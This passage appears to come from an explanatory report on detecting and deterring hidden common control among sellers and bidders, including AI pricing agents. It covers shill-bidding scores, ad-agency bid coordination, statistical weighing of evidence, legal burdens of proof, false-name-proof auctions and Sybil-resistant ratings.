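Shill bidders, who bid on the seller's behalf to push up the price, give a clearer sign of whose profit they serve. They bid actively in auctions they don't want to win, and the seller gains from the higher price. In 2001, American prosecutors charged three men who had used more than 40 eBay accounts to bid in hundreds of art auctions.

Trevathan, Aitkenhead and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Multiple Seller Collusive Shill Bidding*, who recount that case, build on a Shill Score that runs from 0 to 10. The score combines six ratings of a bidder's conduct in one seller's auctions, each between 0 and 1:

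- α: the share of the seller's auctions that the bidder enters;
- β: the share of the bids in those auctions that come from this bidder;
- γ: how rarely the bidder wins;
- δ: how quickly it bids after somebody else;
- ε: how little it adds to the previous bid;
- ζ: how early in the auction it starts.

The score is the weighted average of the ratings, multiplied by 10. If the bidder wins an auction, every rating except γ is zero for that auction, because a shill wants to lose.

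In an illustrative auction, a shill makes seven of the 15 bids, each one dollar above the previous bid, and stops well before the end. The winner pays $33 instead of $21.

An operator can lower the score by using more accounts. Suppose one shill has ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. With equal weights, its score is 8.3. The operator could replace it with two pairs of accounts, send each pair to half of the auctions, and have the accounts in each pair take turns to bid. This halves the first two ratings, α and β, for every account, but the score falls only to 7.2. The other four ratings stay high because the accounts still have to bid early, quickly and in small steps, and then lose.

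Sellers can also reduce the risk of detection by using several accounts, so that the shill appears in only a few of each account's auctions. Trevathan and colleagues counter this by looking for groups of sellers whose auctions the bidder enters unusually often. They recalculate the score for each seller without α and check whether it is similarly high across the group. They tested the method on simulated auctions, which can't show how many honest bidders it would flag on a real site. A bargain hunter who trusts one shop, bids early and drops out when the price rises could also get a high score.

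Another screen looks at the auction instead of the bidder. Namazi and Schadschneider, in *Statistical Properties of Online Auctions*, studied eBay's German site, including 173,315 items on sale on one day in March 2004. The average final price rose with the number of bids raised to the power of about 1.5, so twice as many bids went with nearly three times the price. The researchers marked a normal range of one standard deviation around this curve and ran two checks:

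- Of nine auctions already identified as involving shill bidding, eight fell outside the range.
- Of ten auctions picked at random from outside the range, seven showed clear signs of shill bidding.

However, the range is so narrow that about a third of all auctions would fall outside it if prices follow the distribution the researchers assumed. If seven in ten of those involved shills, shill bidding would affect more than a fifth of all auctions. That seems high, so ten auctions may be too small a sample, or the signs of shill bidding may have been too easy to find. The screen narrows the search but doesn't identify the shill's operator, who may be the seller or a friend.

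### Advertising agencies that bid for rivals

Advertising agencies offer a rare chance to study bids from a known shared decision-maker. Many companies have an agency bid for their search engine advertisements, and one agency may represent several companies that want the same slot. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) gives a simple example. Three advertisers bid 4, 3 and 1 for one slot, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. With separate agencies, the winner pays 3. If the top two share an agency, it can withhold the bid of 3 so that the winner pays 1.

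Search pages usually have several ad slots. In the common form of auction, the highest bidder gets the best slot, the second-highest bidder gets the next best, and so on, and each pays the next-highest bid for each click. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) models an agency that maximises its clients' total profit. Unlike a single owner's plan, the agency's plan works only if no client would do better by leaving and bidding alone. This puts the agency between a cartel and common control, because it chooses all its clients' bids but each client keeps its own profit and can leave.

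The model also allows for an agency that wants to hide. It can submit bids that an observer of a single auction couldn't tell from competitive ones. In this example, an agency represents advertisers 1 and 3:

| Advertiser | Value of a click | Clicks from its slot | Bid under competition | Bid if the agency hides | Bid if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (client) | 5 | 20 | above 3.15 | above 2.90 | above 2.80 |
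| 2 | 4 | 10 | 3.15 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| 3 (client) | 3 | 5 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Search engine's revenue | | | 96 | 86 | 82 |

When the agency hides, it lowers advertiser 3's bid from 2.30 to 1.80 to raise advertiser 1's profit. Advertiser 3 gains nothing, because it keeps the same slot at the same price. But advertiser 2, an independent rival, now pays less and can bid lower itself, which saves advertiser 1 five units.

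Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, found a way to detect the hidden version. Under competition, a bid reveals what a click is worth to the bidder. Advertiser 3's bid of 2.30 implies a value of

(2.30 × 10 − 1.60 × 5) / (10 − 5) = 3,

which is its true value. The bid of 1.80 implies a value of 2, exactly the value of the advertiser just below. In one auction, that could be true. But the search engine keeps adjusting its quality scores, which affect the ranking and the prices, and the agency has to change its bids to keep the implied values equal. If the difference between the two stays around zero in auction after auction, coordination becomes a better explanation than coincidence. If the difference is negative, the agency isn't even trying to look competitive.

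The researchers applied this to 71 popular search terms in a large search engine's own records from 2010 and 2011. The records named the agency behind each bid, and for every term exactly one agency represented two advertisers. For each term, they calculated a 95% interval for the median difference between the implied values:

- For 32 terms, the whole interval was above zero, which they classified as competition.
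- For 36 terms, it included zero, which they classified as hidden coordination.
- For three terms, it was entirely below zero, which they classified as open coordination.

The 39 coordinated terms make up 55% of the total, but that share may be too high. An interval can include zero because the data are noisy, so the rule may count some competitive bidding as coordinated. The other 32 terms looked competitive even though one agency chose both clients' bids, so a competitive result doesn't rule out a common decision-maker.

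For the 36 terms with hidden coordination, the researchers estimated that competition would have raised the search engine's revenue by at most 7.9%, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 10.4%. About three quarters of that amount would have come from independent advertisers, who paid less because the agency's clients competed less. The researchers consider such bidding generally lawful, because the agency decides alone and is independent of its clients. The arrangement might become a hub-and-spoke cartel if the advertisers hired the agency in order to coordinate.

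Decarolis and Rovigatti studied how prices change when control changes, using 21 cases between 2014 and 2017 in which large agency networks bought smaller agencies. The advertisers stayed largely the same, but the network controlled more of their bids. Advertisers' average price per click fell from about $4 to $3 after they hired an agency, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of control, since some may have hired one because they had been bidding badly.

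*From Mad Men to Maths Men* identifies who controlled whom using Redbooks, a commercial directory that linked about 6,000 large American advertisers to their agencies and seven networks. The paper's web appendix says the directory's merger records were checked against a second database. The study matches the directory to data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions and uses software to group related search terms into markets.

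For each market, they calculated how much the purchase alone would raise the Herfindahl index. If two agencies with shares s₁ and s₂ merge, the index rises by (s₁ + s₂)² − s₁² − s₂² = 2s₁s₂. For example, if a network with 30% of a market buys an agency with 10%, the index rises by 0.06. Each purchase affected many markets at once, so the networks are unlikely to have made it because of prices in any one market.

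The average increase in the affected markets was 0.0245, and the researchers estimate that it cut Google's revenue by 11.3%. The fall came from lower prices per click, not from fewer searches or search terms. The estimate covers only the short run, and the American Economic Association notes that it leaves out steps a platform might take to recover the money. It also doesn't isolate the effect of coordinated bids, because a network that buys an agency also brings its own data, software and bargaining power.

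Investigators can use this design on AI agents if the operator of shop A bought shop B on a known date. If B's agent stops undercutting A from that date while its costs and model stay the same, the change of owner is the likely cause. If the new owner also replaced B's model that week, it is hard to tell which change affected the pricing.

The investigator should also check whether A and B still bid in the same auctions. After the network MDC bought the agency Forsman, their clients stopped overlapping on most of the search terms they had shared. After the network WPP bought SHIFT Communications, their clients continued to overlap on most shared terms and began to overlap on new ones. An agency could even alternate between two clients by postcode and quarter of an hour, so that they reach the same audience without ever bidding against each other. There would then be no shared auctions in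 which to test how their bids move together.

### A test the platform can run itself

A marketplace can change one shop's costs itself instead of waiting for a supplier to raise its price. In the kitchen-scale example, it would raise A's commission by €6 a scale, telling only A, and watch what B does before A changes its price. This test is reasoned from the example and is not a proven method.

An independent B responds only to A's price, so it should do nothing until that price changes. A jointly run B also takes account of A's profit per sale. Its condition, 4p₂ = 100 + 2c₂ − c₁ + 2p₁, implies a price cut of €1.50 before A's price changes, because customers who leave B for A are now worth less to the firm. If one program changes both prices at once, B stays at €60 while A goes to €63. The marketplace can compare B's response with what B does when A's price rises for some other reason. An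 independent B should respond the same way whatever caused the rise.

The marketplace could also give A's agent true information that no other seller has, such as advance notice that kitchen scales will appear on the home page on Friday. If B changes its price before the public announcement and before A has done anything visible, the information has probably reached B. One early move could be a coincidence, so the marketplace should repeat the test at random times. Suppose B changes its price in 10% of ordinary hours, but does so in the hour after nine of 20 private notices. If B knew nothing about the notices, the chance of nine or more changes would be less than one in 10,000.

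A leak shows that information passes between the agents, not that they share a profit. A cartel partner or a software supplier that serves both shops could also pass the information on. B's response to a secret change in A's commission is stronger evidence of whose profit B serves, but a cartel that shares its cost figures would respond the same way as a single operator. The marketplace should run both tests on unconnected shops that use the same model and software, to learn how often a response appears without common control.

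These tests would hurt honest sellers. A higher commission hurts A, and advance notice gives it an advantage over D, E and F. The marketplace would need terms that allow such trials, and it would need to keep the changes small and compensate the shops affected. Giving A false information would be hard to defend even with these safeguards.

An operator could still pass both tests by telling each agent at the start never to charge less than €60 and giving neither any information about the other. B then can't respond to A's commission or to a private notice. The joint profit depends on an instruction given before the test began, and the marketplace would have to see that instruction to detect the coordination.

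## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

By this stage, an investigator usually has a list of suspicious pairs but no document that identifies an operator. Some of the pairs are there by chance, so before acting, the investigator has to estimate how many and consider how a mistake would harm the firms involved.

### How many flags are right

In the earlier example of a market with 40 agents, 24 of the 780 pairs have a common operator. Xu and colleagues' residual-correlation screen caught 95.8% of linked pairs and flagged 5.4% of unlinked ones. At those rates, it would flag about 23 linked pairs and 41 unlinked pairs in this market, so only about 36% of its flags would be correct. Most would be wrong because unlinked pairs outnumber linked pairs by more than 30 to one.

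If only six pairs had a common operator, the screen would flag all or nearly all of them along with about 42 others, and 12% of the flags would be right. The false-positive rate matters just as much:

| False-positive rate | Flags that are right, 24 linked pairs | Flags that are right, 6 linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 27% |
| 5.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 10% | 23% | 7% |

How often the screen catches linked pairs matters less than how often it flags unconnected ones. If it caught only 75% of the 24 linked pairs, the share of correct flags would fall from 36% to 31%. An investigator with limited time should therefore spend it measuring the false-positive rate among agents known to be unconnected.

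The investigator doesn't know how many pairs are linked but can estimate it roughly from the number of flags. With L linked pairs, the screen should flag 0.958L + 0.054(780 − L) pairs, so 64 flags would imply that L is about 24. This estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 7% instead of 5.4%, the same 64 flags would imply only about 11 linked pairs.

Flags on different pairs within a group also partly repeat the same information. If the residuals of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do those of B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Flags on all three pairs are therefore weaker evidence than three independent flags would be.

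### Adding a second sign

A second sign can turn a weak flag into a strong one. Suppose the investigator also checks whether two agents' wallets have the same first funder, excluding exchanges, and that 60% of linked pairs share one, compared with 3% of unlinked pairs. The sign is then 20 times as likely in a linked pair. Of the 64 flagged pairs, about 14 linked pairs and one unlinked pair would have it, so about 92% of pairs with both signs would have a common operator.

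Working in odds gives the same result. The odds that a pair is linked start at 24 to 756. The screen result multiplies them by 0.958/0.054 ≈ 17.7, which brings them to 0.56, and the funder evidence multiplies them by 20, which brings them to 11.3, or a probability of about 92%. If only six of the 780 pairs were linked, the same two signs would give 73%.

The figure of 20 is invented, so an investigator has to measure the real one in the market in question, and can't assume a sign is rare just because it looks striking. The absence of the sign is also evidence. About nine of the 23 correctly flagged pairs would have different funders, as would 40 of the 41 wrongly flagged pairs, so a flagged pair without a common funder has only a 19% chance of being linked.

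Multiplying is correct only if the second sign is as informative about pairs that already have the first as it is about pairs in general. Signs with a common cause don't meet this condition. Suppose D and E have different owners but rent space on the same server. Their agents connect from one internet address, stop during the same power cut and receive market data at the same instant. An investigator might treat these as three separate signs that are 20, 10 and 5 times more likely in linked pairs, multiply these numbers to get 1,000, and conclude that the probability of a common operator is 97%. But if the second and third signs appear whenever two agents share a server, whoever runs them, they add nothing to the first, and the probability is 39%.

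Timing and residual correlation may overlap as evidence. In the Ethereum auction, many of the most highly correlated pairs also bid at nearly the same time, and some of them may have had similar connections rather than a common controller. Multiplying the weight of the timing evidence by the weight of the correlation evidence would count that similarity twice.

An investigator can check whether two signs overlap by counting how many unconnected pairs have both. If 5.4% of 756 unconnected pairs have a high correlation and 5% bid at the same time, about two pairs should have both signs by coincidence. If 20 do, the signs are related, and the investigator should use the observed rate for the combination, which is 20 in 756.

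Searching for a second sign can also mislead an investigator. If the investigator checks 20 independent signs, each of which appears in 5% of unlinked pairs, an unlinked pair has a 64% chance of matching on at least one. The investigator should choose the signs in advance and record the ones that didn't match.

Evidence that the agents are independent belongs in the same calculation. If A and B regularly undercut each other in a way that is ten times more likely in unlinked pairs than in linked ones, a 92% probability of common control falls to 53%.

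### Five steps, from watching to penalties

The right response depends on the probability that a pair is linked and on how much harm each mistake would do. Let W be the harm from acting against an unlinked pair, and M the harm from leaving a linked pair alone. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when the probability of a link exceeds W/(W + M). If a needless question does a tenth as much harm as a missed link, the threshold is about 9%, so the investigator can question every flagged pair in the example. If a wrongful suspension does nine times as much harm as a missed link, the threshold is 90%, and only the pairs with both signs narrowly exceed it.

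Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose a similar order for agents suspected of collusion. Weak flags lead to closer scrutiny, stronger ones to audits, and the strongest to sanctions. For suspected common control, it could look like this:

| Step | Evidence that could justify it | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A flag from one screen | Harm continues during the wait |
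| Ask for a declaration | A flag that stands out among unconnected agents on the same model | A dishonest operator learns of the inquiry |
| Demand records | Two signs with separate causes | Honest firms have to reveal business secrets |
| Treat as one operator | Records of who decides and who profits, or several separate signs | Two real rivals lose the right to compete |
| Penalise | Proof of control and proof of a breach | An innocent firm loses its business |

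Monitoring costs the firms nothing, but an operator who suspects they are being monitored may behave well until the monitoring ends. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing agents at random as well as when they are flagged, so that agents can't predict when they will be audited.

For the second step, they point to certificates of independent bidding, in which firms attest that they haven't consulted competitors. A false certificate makes prosecution easier. But the usual wording can miss common control. A firm that runs both A and B can truthfully say it consulted no competitor, because B isn't one. A better question is whether anyone who can change this agent's instructions, or who shares in its profit, has the same power over or interest in another account in the market. A firm with several lawful brands can simply answer yes.

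A demand for records should include an order to preserve them, because an operator can delete an agent's instructions and memory within seconds of receiving the demand. The most useful records usually show who edited the instructions and where the profits went.

The marketplace can treat A and B as one operator without accusing them of anything. It can add their sales together when measuring market shares, let only one of them into each advertising auction, and ignore ratings that one gives the other. It can reverse these measures if new evidence appears. A mistake still does harm, because excluding a genuine rival from an auction may lower the price the marketplace receives and take customers away from that rival.

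Running several shops is often lawful, so to justify a penalty the investigator must prove a breach, such as a false declaration or a sham bid, as well as common control. Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion for agents: confinement to low-value or closely watched trading, removal for a fixed time, and a permanent ban for severe or repeated breaches. The World Bank uses fixed-term exclusions for its own contracts, and barred L.S.D. Construction & Supplies for four and a half years over collusive and corrupt practices in a Philippine project.

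Banning an agent or account achieves little if the operator can return with a slightly altered copy. Idowu and colleagues regard this as an open problem, because nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. In cases of common control, penalizing the operator is a partial solution, but the investigator must know who the operator is, not just that A and B share one.

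Penalties that are too broad also discourage lawful conduct. A firm that runs two honest brands might close one to avoid suspicion, and buyers would then have less choice.

### Who has to prove the link

The party that alleges a breach normally has to prove it, and EU competition law applies this rule to authorities and firms alike. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A flag that is right 36% of the time meets neither standard. A calculated 92% may meet the civil standard, but the accused operator can challenge the assumptions behind it about the number of linked pairs and the strength of each sign.

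The law sometimes shifts part of the burden of proof. EU courts presume that a parent company that owns all the shares in a subsidiary has decisive influence over it, unless the parent shows otherwise. Bids that move together create no such presumption, but they may justify questions. A public buyer that has doubts about linked bidders must question them and give them a chance to answer.

A marketplace can set a lower standard of proof in its terms of business because it acts under a contract, but it still owes sellers some procedure. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires a platform to give reasons when it suspends a seller for breaking its terms, and it bars larger platforms from deciding complaints by software alone.

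A marketplace could arguably require more of the operator once the signs of common control are strong, because the operator holds the instructions, logs and bank records and can easily produce them. But an honest firm can't prove the absence of every possible link, so a fair compromise is to ask specific questions that it can answer. If the operator refuses, the marketplace might reasonably count that against it, though the operator may be protecting trade secrets in the records.

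An operator can rebut a suspicion in several ways:

- It can explain the sign. Two wallets may have withdrawn money from one exchange, whose records show two customers.
- It can show that other people make the decisions and receive the profit at the other shop.
- It can point to unconnected agents on the same software that behave just as much alike.
- It can admit the link and show that it was lawful, or that separate teams prepared the bids.

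An honest operator can't rebut the charge if the marketplace says only that its system found a link. But if the marketplace discloses everything, dishonest operators learn which traces to hide. It could describe the sign it found and the dates without revealing its thresholds.

The investigation could also help D and E coordinate if they turn out to be real rivals, because the investigator may show D's costs and instructions to E so that E can contest the link. An independent auditor would avoid this by examining both sets of records and reporting only whether D and E have the same owner.

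### Counting decision-makers instead of proving a conspiracy

Xu and colleagues found no statistic that separates conspiring firms from one firm with several identities. They argue that regulators should avoid part of the difficulty by instead measuring how many independent decision-makers a market contains. A market in which half the bidders act as one has a problem even if no one broke a law.

They counted the bidders in one day of the Ethereum auction three ways, measuring each bidder's share by how often it held the leading bid. The last column shows how many equal-sized firms would produce the same Herfindahl index.

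| How bidders are counted | Units | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Identities grouped by labelled operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Groups of bidders that behave alike added | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index exceeds 0.18. The Ethereum auction's index is well below that threshold by the first count and well above it by the second.

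The second figure is the more reliable of the two higher ones. Merging two units always raises the index, so if the labels are right, 0.2277 is a minimum for that day, and any undiscovered links would raise it. But the labels covered only 24 of the 48 bidders in the data behind them, and the researchers had no third source to check them against.

The third figure depends on the correlation screen, and wrong mergers raise the index just as correct ones do. When the researchers grouped bidders by behaviour alone, the increase over the first count ranged from 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. When they changed only the order in which the program resolved ties, the increase ranged from 63% to 189%. The groups still contained real information, since random groups of the same sizes seldom raised the index as much (p = 0.0008).

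At one setting, the program falsely merged two separately labelled operators, which together held 17.5% of the leading bids. If the third count contained the same false merger, it would account for at most 0.015 of the 0.05 difference between the last two rows.

A deeper objection to the third count is that it relies on behaviour to form its groups, even though Xu and colleagues recommend counting because behaviour can't distinguish a conspiracy from common control. It may therefore count two firms as one operator when they are conspiring, or when they are independent but have similar information. The result is better understood as the number of blocs whose members bid alike. That number can help an auctioneer estimate how much competition to expect and help a regulator decide where to demand records.

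A high index can't establish liability, because it doesn't show who hid a link, whether anyone relied on the bidders being separate, or whether a bloc has one owner or several. Treating a bloc as a single firm in court could help a cartel, whose members could argue that the regulator had counted them as one.

### Auction rules and false names

A market can also adopt rules that make hidden identities less profitable, which gives operators less reason to create them and removes the need to detect them. Auctions show both the potential and the drawbacks of this approach.

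Suppose a marketplace sells two advertising slots, one in the morning and one in the evening. The firm behind A and B values each slot at 6. A rival wants both slots or neither and values the pair at 8. The marketplace uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which gives the slots to the bidders who value them most in total and charges each winner the loss its presence causes the other bidders.

If the firm bids under one name, it wins both slots. Without the firm, the rival would have received a value of 8, so the firm pays 8 and gains 12 − 8 = 4.

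Now A bids 6 for the morning and B bids 6 for the evening. They win again, but each pays less. Without A's bid, the rival would win and the other bidders' total value would be 8. With A's bid, that total is 6, all from B. A therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2, and B pays 2 by the same calculation. The firm pays 4 instead of 8 because, under the rule, B's gain counts as a benefit to somebody else.

Makoto Yokoo and others call these false-name bids. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002), the values are 7 and 7 against 12, and the payment falls from 12 to 10. In *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010), the values are 6 and 5 against 8, and the payment falls from 8 to 5.

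False names can also cause goods to go to a bidder who values them less. In an example from *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010), one bidder values a pair of items at $100 and another values it at $80. The second bidder uses two names to bid $80 for each item separately and wins both for $40 in total.

No auction of this kind can be immune to false names and still always give the goods to those who value them most. Yokoo and colleagues proved this, and an example with numbers shows why. Suppose such an auction existed:

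1. D wants only the morning slot and E only the evening slot, each at 7. A rival wants the pair at 10. D and E should win.
2. D would still win if it declared any value above 3, because that plus E's 7 exceeds 10. The auction therefore can't charge D more than about 3, or D would gain by declaring less. The same applies to E.
3. One firm that values both slots at 7 each could pose as D and E and pay about 6. To remove that temptation, the auction must charge it no more than about 6 under a single name.
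4. Another firm values each slot at only 4, or 8 for both, so the rival should win. But if this firm claims to value them at 7 each, it gets both for about 6 and gains 2. It has a reason to lie, so the auction isn't immune to manipulation after all.

An auctioneer who wants a rule that is immune to bidders using multiple names must accept some waste. The simplest safe rule sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. A bidder then gains nothing by splitting into two names. But if separate firms D and E value one slot each at 6 and the rival values the pair at 8, the rival gets both slots, which produce a value of 8 instead of the 12 they would produce if D and E each got one.

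Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) calculated in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* that, under some fairly mild conditions, an auction rule immune to false-name bids can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value when m different goods are sold. That is two thirds for two goods and one fifth for nine. These are worst cases, and the loss on an ordinary day may be much smaller.

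The sacrifice is often unnecessary. Yokoo and colleagues show that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is safe from false-name bids when having some items never makes a bidder value others more, as with identical units that are each worth no more than the last. The problem in the example arose because one slot alone was worthless to a rival. When items complement each other only weakly, false names do limited damage to efficiency, and an auctioneer may prefer to tolerate them.

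Another option is to check identities only where using a false name would be profitable. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, describes checking whether the bids in selected groups came from different parties, and discarding some of them if they didn't. In the example, the marketplace would check only A and B. If it discarded B's bid, the rival's 8 would beat A's 6, and the firm would lose both slots, a worse result than if it had bid under one name. This approach requires far fewer checks, but each one still needs reliable evidence of who the operator is.

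### Ratings that cost money to fake

A hidden operator can also make a shop look popular by having its identities buy from one another. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose a rating that makes this expensive. They drew on 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents made through the x402 system.

Their system rates a new provider separately for each buyer. It looks for a path from the buyer to a provider the buyer has already paid, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to the new provider. The sums paid at each stage limit how much the path can add to the rating.

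Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4. An operator creates 100 identities, and each pays the operator's own shop $1,000. These payments cost the operator only transaction fees, and they don't raise the shop's rating because none of the identities has paid the weather service. If the identities then pay the weather service $3 in total, the shop's rating can rise to at most $3.

Ramji and colleagues prove this as a general bound. If an operator pays m dollars to outside providers, its own shop's rating can't exceed m, however many identities the operator uses. In one of their three versions, the rating also can't exceed the buyer's past spending, which is $4 here.

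They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 between them. To rank first for every buyer under the best-performing version, an attacker would have had to spend $8,259, or 20% of that sum. The attack cost $358 against a simpler method, which counts how many of a provider's customers also use the buyer's existing providers. The two were about equally good at predicting which new provider a buyer would choose, and each ranked the right one first for about 23% of buyers.

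The version with the second bound was less useful. It ranked the right provider first for only about 5% of buyers, because many candidates tied at the maximum.

A single valuable buyer is less protected. An attacker could reach first place for the biggest spender for $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The true cost may be even lower, because the calculation treats payments to outside providers as lost, although the attacker might have a use for the services it receives in return.

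The bound of m dollars also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, which may be false under common control. If one operator runs shops A and B, and a customer has bought from A, the operator can create identities that pay both shops, and all the money comes back to it. In two of the three versions of the system, it could then raise B's rating for that customer without limit, paying only the fees. In the third, the customer's own past spending would still set a limit. The system therefore protects buyers better from strangers than from the hidden partner of a shop they already use.

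New buyers get no ratings at all, because they have no payments from which a path could start.

### Charges, deposits and limits per operator

The most direct way to discourage extra identities is to charge for them, but a small charge may not be enough. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) shows this with an example in which participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of names each one uses. If there are three rival names and each name costs 0.1, a player gains 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one name and 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8 with two. The player would do best with 14 names, for a gain of about 6.8.

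The charge would have to exceed 1.5 to make a second name unprofitable here. An honest participant with one name would then lose 60% of a share worth 2.5.

A refundable deposit is easier on honest participants but deters less. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up 100 for a month costs about 0.42. In a contest for a reward of 10, a deposit would have to be about 360 per name to deter as much as a charge of 1.5. Ramji and colleagues add that deposits require buyers and sellers to agree on them before trading, which is awkward for agents that make payments of a cent.

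Deposits work better when the operator can lose them. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder who uses two names in an auction. The bid under the first name wins one item and helps the second name win another for nothing. The bidder then abandons the first name without paying. In their example the free item is worth $20 to the bidder, so forfeiting a deposit of more than $20 on the abandoned name would remove the profit.

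Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's remedy is to reduce the total reward as more names appear. For instance, the organiser could halve each name's share whenever another name joins. A participant with three rivals would then receive 1.25 under one name, or 0.625 under each of two names, and so would gain nothing from the second name. But four honest participants would share only 5 of the original 10.

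A limit per operator, such as one advertising slot each, seems to avoid these problems, but the marketplace can enforce it only if it already knows which accounts belong together. Conitzer and Yokoo note that demanding proof of identity drives users away. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be generous because many people may share an address, so it would still allow a few false names, which can be enough to profit in an auction. A strict limit per operator also gives operators a new reason to hide which accounts they control. If a second slot is worth 6 and the marketplace discovers one hidden identity in five, the penalty must exceed 30 to make hiding unprofitable on average.

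Under any of these rules, the firm behind A, B and C could still charge more for kitchen scales, because some of the customers who leave A would buy from B or C. It would gain less this way if there were more independent sellers. With five independent rivals instead of three, B and C would pick up about three of every ten customers that A loses, instead of four. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and forced them to launch low-cost brands.
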